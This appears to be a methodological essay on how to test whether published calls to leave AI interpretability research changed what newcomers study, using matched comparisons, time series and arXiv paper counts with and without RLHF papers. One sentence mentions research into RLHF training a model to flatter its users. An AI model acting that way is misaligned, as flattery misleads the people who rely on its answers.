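Counts can also mislead when agendas of different sizes grow at the same rate. If interpretability and evaluations both grow by half, gaining 200 and 150 newcomers, the difference looks like a positive effect of 50. Comparing the logarithms of the counts fixes this, because equal percentage growth produces equal changes in the logarithm. It also removes the effect of the whole field's size, because the ratio between two agendas' shares equals the ratio between their counts.

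Another option is to compare papers in the conference tracker that have a connection to the alignment community with those that don't. If interpretability's share falls more among the connected papers, that is some evidence of an effect. Shares are calculated within each group, so a connected author who moves to evaluations doesn't change the comparison group's shares. However, the estimate is imprecise. With 150 connected and 804 unconnected papers in each of two years, and a third of each group on interpretability, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' changes is about 11.6 percentage points.

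Even with a good comparison, the basic method gives only an average change. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that an initial drop and a later recovery can cancel out. If an essay put people off interpretability for a year and they then came back, it might appear to have had no effect.

### Matched comparison

Any one comparison agenda may have an unusual year, so a matched comparison uses the average of several topics that were growing in the same way before the event.

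Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) used this design in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that were not linked to a prize. The matched topics' growth had to be statistically indistinguishable from the prizewinner's topic in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures that included papers, citations and new entrants.

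They then measured the gap in each later year as

Δ = ln(Y) − ln(Ỹ)

where Y is the prizewinning topic's figure and Ỹ is the average for its matches. If a criticised agenda had 190 papers a year after a call and its matched average was 210, Δ would be −0.10, or about 9.5% fewer papers than expected.

Ten years after a prize, the prizewinning topics had about 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than their matches. The gap began in the first year. Jin and colleagues also compared a subset of 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that grant funding didn't explain the growth.

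This gives a rough scale for the effect of a call. If the gap in new entrants grew evenly over the ten years, it grew by about 3% a year. A call that discouraged entry at the same pace would cut an agenda's share of newcomers from 40% to about 37.6% after two years, if the people it lost joined other agendas. That fall of 2.4 points is close to the invented estimate for Nanda's interview, and too small to detect in most of the data sources. Prizes also bring publicity and often money, so an essay may well have less influence.

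Jin and colleagues call their findings non-causal. The matching makes it unlikely that prizewinning topics were already growing faster, but a prize committee may recognise a topic that is about to take off. A critic could similarly foresee an agenda's decline and write about it just before it starts. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studies the premature deaths of eminent life scientists. Timing is less of a worry there, because such deaths are seldom related to a field's prospects.

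Matched comparisons could also double-count people who leave a matched topic to enter the prizewinning one. Jin and colleagues found no abnormal growth in the matched topics after the prize year, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

Alignment has far fewer topics to choose from, and none of the conference tracker's other agendas has as many papers as interpretability. A researcher could instead look for matches among non-safety machine-learning topics at the same conferences. This would avoid the double-counting, because few newcomers to alignment would leave for those topics. But the comparison would not account for anything that affects only safety research, such as a new safety grant programme.

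### False dates and uncriticised agendas

Researchers can check each method on cases where the true effect is zero. For example, they could pretend that Segerie published his essay in August 2021, and use only papers too early to have responded to the real one. If the method still finds a 6-point effect, then finding 6 points with the real date is weak evidence that the essay changed anything. Repeating the check with several false dates shows how large an effect tends to arise by chance.

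*Trends in null hypothesis significance testing* examines how often papers used significance tests before and after 2016, when the American Statistical Association issued a critical statement about them. As a related check, it separately looks for the dates of any changes without assuming that 2016 was special. If a similar search found that interpretability's largest change came well before a call could have affected papers, it would be hard to credit the call with that change. The search should only be a check, though, because looking for the best date will usually turn one up.

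The other check treats each uncriticised agenda as if someone had criticised it. If interpretability's fall is larger than the others', the call looks more important. But with the tracker's 17 agendas, even the largest fall would miss the usual 5% threshold, because each agenda would have a 1 in 17 (5.9%) chance of having the largest fall if the order were random. Silva and Oduro's 19 agendas would also miss it, at 5.3%. Some of these agendas are also too small to be useful. In control, for example, a couple of extra papers would look like rapid growth.

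The small number of calls is a bigger limitation. In Jin and colleagues' data, only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches. The average effect was clear because the data covered thousands of topics, but someone who studied one prize could easily have picked a topic from the other 40%. A researcher who finds no effect of Segerie's essay can't conclude that calls in general fail, and one positive result could be equally unrepresentative.

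The calls also overlap. Van Leeuwen and colleagues show how badly this can affect estimates, using the mathematics scores of 42,633 Dutch pupils before and after two school closures that began nine months apart. Treating the closures as one event, they estimated that the slope of pupils' progress fell by 7.3. When they added a separate jump for the second closure, the estimated fall was 1.5. When they also allowed the trend to curve, the slope appeared to rise by 38.5. There were too few test dates to separate the effects, so adding more pupils wouldn't have helped.

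Nanda's interview and his team's December post are even closer together, with far less data. A researcher who treats them as one event can't tell which text mattered, or separate their effect from that of anything else that happened in those months. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend studying an intervention that starts in different places at different times, so that a coincidental event in one place doesn't affect the results from the others. Calls to leave several agendas, published years apart, would allow a similar comparison.

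### Appeals without money

A call for scientists to change their statistical practice is a close parallel to a call to leave a crowded agenda, because it carries no grant and usually no penalty. In 1962, the psychologist Jacob Cohen showed that many published studies had low statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. *Do studies of statistical power have an effect* compares studies in the same journal 24 years apart and concludes that the long-term impact was "nil". Median power for a medium-sized effect was 0.46 in 1960 and 0.37 in 1984, and only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power.

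That may be too strong. Power fell because researchers had begun using stricter thresholds to adjust for multiple tests. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that it would have fallen further without Cohen's paper. Still, if his paper had much influence on how researchers planned their studies, more than two experiments would probably have mentioned power.

A later test had a similar result. Two journals of physiology and pharmacology published a series of editorials in 2011 asking for better statistical reporting. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* (Diong, Butler and colleagues, 2018) compared 202 papers from before the series with 199 from after it and found no evidence of improvement. In both periods, at least 90% of papers failed to report exact p-values for their main analyses. With samples this size, the study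 could have missed an improvement of less than about 8 percentage points in some of the other measures. However, reporting an exact p-value takes almost no effort, unlike changing research agenda, which can take months of retraining.

Psychologists have also responded slowly to complaints that they study too many Americans. *Accelerating the science and practice of psychology beyond WEIRD biases* describes an influential paper which found that 68% of samples in leading American journals came from the United States. When others repeated the analysis for 2014–2018, the figure was 62%. The complaints may not have caused even that 6-point fall. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* finds that psychological research as a whole became less Western, mostly because of the many recent publications from China, so the shift didn't require any researcher to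 change whom they studied.

These results suggest that a published appeal often has little or no effect. They are an imperfect guide to calls to leave an agenda, because they concern how people do research rather than what they study. They also combine experienced authors with newcomers, who might have responded more.

### Why established scientists may be harder to move

Offering money doesn't make established scientists easy to redirect either. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the NIH set aside grants for particular topics, typically $2–3 million in total per competition. From researchers' decisions about whether to apply, he estimated how much money would compensate them for moving away from their previous work. For a 30% change of direction, a common size in his data, the amount was roughly $4 million, more than any of the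 NIH's usual grants (Myers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, 2019).

Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which gives a different figure of an extra $1 million a year for a change of one standard deviation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but both are large. Closeness to a researcher's previous work mattered much more than funding. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

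Myers also compared researchers whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more work on the target topic than they otherwise would have, but the effect faded after four to five years. If a grant's effect fades that quickly, a test of whether newcomers heeded a call should look at their first project and at what they are working on several years later.

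Scientists who change topic may also do less successful work. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that the further researchers move from their previous focus, the less impact their new work has, which they call the "pivot penalty". One explanation is that their expertise, reputation and professional contacts belong to the old field. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, 2025), the evaluator praised the data but raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

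Newcomers have less to lose by changing direction, and many do. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5%, the applicant was trying to enter a different subject from their previous degree.

After adjusting for grades and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues still found that the average change of subject was associated with a probability of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, compared with a typical 15%. Students who had changed subject also took longer to graduate, but they published as much as others and received as many citations. The admission penalty seemed to be about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field, but on the main measure that difference could have been due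 to chance. Some of the penalty may also reflect weaknesses in the applicants that the data didn't capture.

Moving between alignment agendas is usually a smaller step than moving between university subjects, because many of the same programming and machine-learning skills apply. A newcomer who has spent months on interpretability would give up some specialised knowledge by switching, but much less than someone with ten years of publications and a team to support.

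However, after ten years, prizewinning topics had 47% more highly cited scientists working on them than matched topics did, a larger gap than for new entrants in general. Established scientists can publish on a newly popular topic without giving up their old one, but heeding a call to leave an agenda requires giving it up. Established researchers may find it easier to add a project on control than to close an interpretability team.

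If newcomers generally switch agendas more easily than experienced researchers, a larger fall among newcomers is weaker evidence that they heeded Segerie. The same gap could appear after disappointing research results or a change in funding. To credit the essay, a researcher would need to show that the gap was wider than after earlier changes unrelated to any call.

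## Worked example: interpretability papers from 2021 to 2025

A 2026 LessWrong post on the history of AI safety, the source of the earlier totals for evaluations and interpretability grants, also gives yearly paper counts for 23 agendas. The counts come from arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post preprints. They include years before and after Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023, so they seem to offer a test of whether people heeded him.

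### How the creator counted the papers

For each agenda, the post counts, by submission date, the papers in chosen subject categories whose titles or abstracts match a set of synonyms. The interpretability search covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. An earlier version also included the word "interpretability" alone, which matched many general machine learning papers, and removing it cut the count severalfold.

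The total for all safety papers comes from one combined search, in which arXiv counts each paper once. Adding up the separate counts for each agenda would have counted any paper that matched two agendas twice. The last column below is the first count divided by the second.

| Year | Interpretability papers | All safety papers | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 19.7% |
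| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19.0% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14.0% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 11.7% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17.2% |

(The conference tracker also has 657 interpretability papers, but that is its total for 2019 to 2026, and the match is a coincidence.)

The creator warns that these counts are only a proxy for research activity, and that the shape of each curve is more reliable than the exact numbers, partly because a term often becomes common after the work it describes has begun. Sparse autoencoders became popular only around the end of 2023, so researchers doing similar work in 2021 would have used other words. That would make the early interpretability counts too low and the growth too steep. "Probing" has a different problem, because linguists with no interest in safety also use the term when they test how language models represent grammar.

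The creator also widened the searches several times and says this caused much of the apparent growth in earlier versions. The final version uses the same search for every year, so the widening shouldn't create a trend within one agenda. Comparisons between agendas are less reliable because some searches are much broader than others.

An automated search can miss many relevant papers. A commenter on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, said that its automated labels had missed about half of the papers by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The IAPS researchers replied that they had reviewed the labels and corrected them where necessary, but keyword counts normally skip that step. If a keyword search found 50% of interpretability papers in 2024 and 73% in 2025, that improvement alone would produce the whole rise in the share between those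 years.

### Three conclusions from the same numbers

The number of interpretability papers rose every year and more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025, which could be evidence that newcomers ignored the critics. But the share fell from 19.0% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2024, which could be evidence that they heeded Segerie. The share then rose by 5.5 points in the year after Wentworth's December 2024 essay, which could suggest that criticism drives people towards interpretability.

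The calls came too late to have had much effect on papers published by the end of 2025. According to the earlier timetable, a newcomer needs about seven or eight months to go from reading a call to posting a preprint, so Wentworth's readers would have posted their first papers in July or August 2025 at the earliest. Wentworth also never asked anyone to leave interpretability. Newcomers who heeded Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda would have posted their first papers in early 2026.

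Segerie's essay has a similar timing problem. The first preprints it influenced would have appeared around March 2024, but about two-thirds of the fall in interpretability's share had happened by the end of 2023. If the share had stayed at 19.0% until he published on 17 August, and people posted papers evenly through the year, it would have had to drop to about 6% for the rest of 2023 to bring the yearly figure down to 14.0%. Many researchers would have had to leave interpretability within days of the essay, and some would have had to return in 2024.

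The part of the fall late enough to reflect his essay is small. If each year's papers are treated as a random sample, the 2.3-point drop in 2024 has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so it could be due to chance. The rise in 2025 has a margin of error of 1.8 points and is hard to explain by chance.

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell in 2023 because other safety work grew faster. Interpretability papers increased by 54% that year, while all other safety papers more than doubled, from 346 to 765. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also reports an especially large increase in 2023, using a different collection of articles and its own definition of safety. Much of the new work may have had little to do with the choices that alignment newcomers face.

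### Removing papers on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The creator's search for this agenda also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate scoring model.

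Papers on RLHF multiplied as companies adopted the technique for commercial chatbots. If all of them are counted as safety papers, they make up 7% of the safety total in 2021 and 47% in 2025. This growth could easily lower interpretability's share even if no one left interpretability.

Removing them gives

share = I / (T − f·R)

where I is the number of interpretability papers, T is the total, R is the number of RLHF papers, and f is the fraction of those RLHF papers that the total includes. The table shows the result for three values of f.

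| Year | RLHF papers | Share if the total includes none of them | Share if it includes half | Share if it includes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 19.7% | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| 2022 | 43 | 19.0% | 20.0% | 21.1% |
| 2023 | 275 | 14.0% | 16.6% | 20.3% |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 11.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 17.2% | 22.5% | 32.3% |

If the total includes all the RLHF papers, the apparent response to Segerie disappears. Interpretability's share of the remaining papers stays between 20% and 22% for four years, then jumps to 32.3%.

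In the notes, the creator describes the combined search as one for "safety-specific phrases" but doesn't list the phrases, so it's unclear whether the total includes RLHF papers. The creator also argues that RLHF stopped being a safety topic when it became standard practice, which suggests that the search might miss many of them. Someone who only wants to make a chatbot more helpful may never mention safety in an abstract. The post links each count to its search, so a researcher could check the phrases and count how many RLHF papers they match.

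Until somebody does that, the fall between 2022 and 2024 could be anywhere from zero to about seven points. The rise in 2025 is better supported, since it appears in all three columns. If the total includes at least 31% of the RLHF papers, the 2025 share without them is also higher than the 2021 share.

Some papers may match both searches, such as one that uses sparse autoencoders to study how RLHF changes a model. These should be removed from the interpretability count too, so the figures in the last two columns are slightly too high. The overlap can't easily explain the jump in 2025. For that year's figure to fall from 32.3% to the 2024 figure of 21.8%, about 214 of the 657 interpretability papers would also have to be about RLHF, even if none of the 2024 papers were.

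The interpretability percentages may also not be true shares, because a paper on probing that uses none of the safety phrases would be in the interpretability count but missing from the total. In the extreme case where the total includes no interpretability papers, adding them would give shares of 16.4% in 2021, 10.5% in 2024 and 14.7% in 2025. The levels change, but the share still falls and then rises.

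There is no outside standard for deciding which total is right. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that the leading research repositories have no single category for AI safety, and that researchers haven't agreed on what belongs in it. Leaving out most of the RLHF papers seems better for testing Segerie's call, because he didn't recommend RLHF as an alternative to interpretability, and most people who publish on it were probably never choosing between alignment agendas.

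But some newcomers study RLHF for safety reasons, for instance to find out when it trains a model to flatter its users. If they had left interpretability to do so, removing every RLHF paper would hide that move. A careful researcher would keep papers on RLHF's failures and risks, remove those that only try to improve a model's performance, and set this rule before seeing the shares.

### Fitting a trend to five points

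An interrupted time series needs a prior trend, and this dataset has only three yearly totals up to 2023. The model described earlier estimates four values. With the break placed after 2023, two of them, the jump and the change in slope, can always be chosen to fit the 2024 and 2025 totals exactly, so we can't use the fit to distinguish an effect of the essay from an ordinary fluctuation.

The three earlier years are also too few to show how much the share normally varies. A straight line through them, with RLHF papers left in, predicts 11.9% for 2024, close to the actual 11.7%. The 95% range around that prediction is plus or minus 40 percentage points, from far below zero to more than half of all safety papers, so the match is not strong evidence that Segerie's essay had no effect.

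The choice of years is also debatable. Some might exclude 2023 because Segerie published during that year. The next table shows how far the actual share was above or below the trend under each choice, assuming the total includes all RLHF papers.

| Years used for the trend | RLHF papers | Gap in 2024 | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Kept | −5.9 points | +0.3 points |
| 2021–2023 | Kept | −0.2 points | +8.1 points |
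| 2021–2022 | Removed | +0.8 points | +11.4 points |
| 2021–2023 | Removed | +1.7 points | +12.7 points |

Only the combination in the top row passes the five-point threshold suggested for Segerie's essay. It is also one of the worst choices, because it ignores a year when the share was already falling, before his readers could have published anything. A researcher who tried all four combinations and reported only the top row could claim that the essay had reduced interpretability's share by almost six points.

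Even 2021 isn't a clean baseline. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability recalls leaving it out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety. Any trend fitted to the early years may already reflect the choices of some people who had listened to such critics.

### What monthly counts would add

Because the creator counted papers by submission date, a researcher could run the same searches month by month, which would give 60 data points for the five years, including 31 full months before Segerie's essay. If most of the 2023 decline came between January and July, his essay could not have caused it. Monthly data would also fit the test window suggested earlier, March 2024 to February 2025, which the yearly totals split across two years.

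Monthly counts could also help identify confounds. If the number of interpretability papers began rising faster a few months after the release of Gemma Scope in July 2024, those tools would be a plausible cause. Yearly counts can't separate the release from the first papers by Segerie's readers, because both fall in the same year.

The early months would be noisy because there were only about 29 safety papers a month in 2021, which gives one month's share a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. By 2025 the average was about 318 papers a month and the margin about 4 points. Grouping the early months into quarters would cut the 2021 margin to about 8 points. Researchers also tend to post papers around conference deadlines, so the model would need to allow for the time of year.

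The daily tags on *The Guardrail* could supply monthly counts for future papers. For past years, the database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* may be more useful because it lists individual papers. A researcher could remove the RLHF papers one at a time, see which ones also concern interpretability, and look up their authors. The database's creator has been working on adding forum posts, which would need to be excluded from the paper total so that their addition isn't mistaken for a change in what people study.

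However, counting papers more often wouldn't correct the distortion caused by the choice of total. If the number of RLHF papers grew steadily throughout each year, monthly shares would show the same misleading decline in finer detail.

### No visible departure by 2025

The data show no sign that researchers had left interpretability by 2025. The number of interpretability papers rose from 257 to 657 in a year, and their share of the total rose whether or not RLHF papers are counted.

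Interpretability's share of the conference papers sorted by Silva and Oduro fell by about seven points from its 2021–2024 average to 2025, while its share on arXiv rose by 3.4 points over the same comparison, from 13.8% to 17.2%. Publication delay may explain part of the difference, since many papers at a 2025 conference first appeared as preprints in 2024. The two sources also define safety and interpretability differently. Both show more interpretability papers in 2025 than before, so neither supports the idea that people left interpretability in large numbers.

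A call could still have slowed the growth. Suppose researchers would have written 730 interpretability papers in 2025 without any criticism of the agenda, and critics persuaded them to write a tenth of those papers on other safety topics instead. The count would be 657, and the share would be 17.2% instead of 19.1%. We couldn't detect the 73 missing papers from these counts because there is no comparison group.

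The counts also don't separate newcomers from other researchers. A professor's twentieth interpretability paper counts the same as a student's first. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 300 to 600, while interpretability papers on arXiv increased eightfold. Dedicated safety staff probably didn't become four times as productive. More likely, many of the new papers came from other researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the announcement of the conference tracker, attributes most of the growth in safety papers to researchers outside dedicated safety organisations. Newcomers to alignment could have left interpretability while university groups with no connection to alignment took it up.

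### Why the December 2025 call needs other data

DeepMind's interpretability team published its call on 1 December 2025, one month before the series ends. Even experienced researchers would have struggled to change method and post a paper in that time. The creator's figures for 2026 cover only the first half, so comparing them with a full year would make agendas seem to shrink.

Waiting for the full 2026 count would not be enough, because heeding this call could raise or lower the count. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends simple methods, including prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's chain of thought. Papers by someone who gave up sparse autoencoders for probing would still match the keyword search, but papers by someone who solved the same problem with prompting alone might not, even though the team would approve. The team also asks more researchers to adopt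 this approach with it, and those who came from other fields could increase the count.

A better test would compare kinds of work within interpretability. Arb's survey, Shallow Review, lists 44 papers on sparse coding and three on pragmatic interpretability. The call can't have affected this baseline, because the survey stopped collecting work the day before the team published its call. The baseline is rough, because some papers under "other interpretability" might fit the pragmatic label.

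A researcher could read the 2025 papers and a set from late 2026, and count how many in each set compared a method with a simple alternative on an objective task. Reading the papers would also avoid problems with new vocabulary. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into readable text. A search for "sparse autoencoders" would miss a paper on them unless its abstract also used that term.
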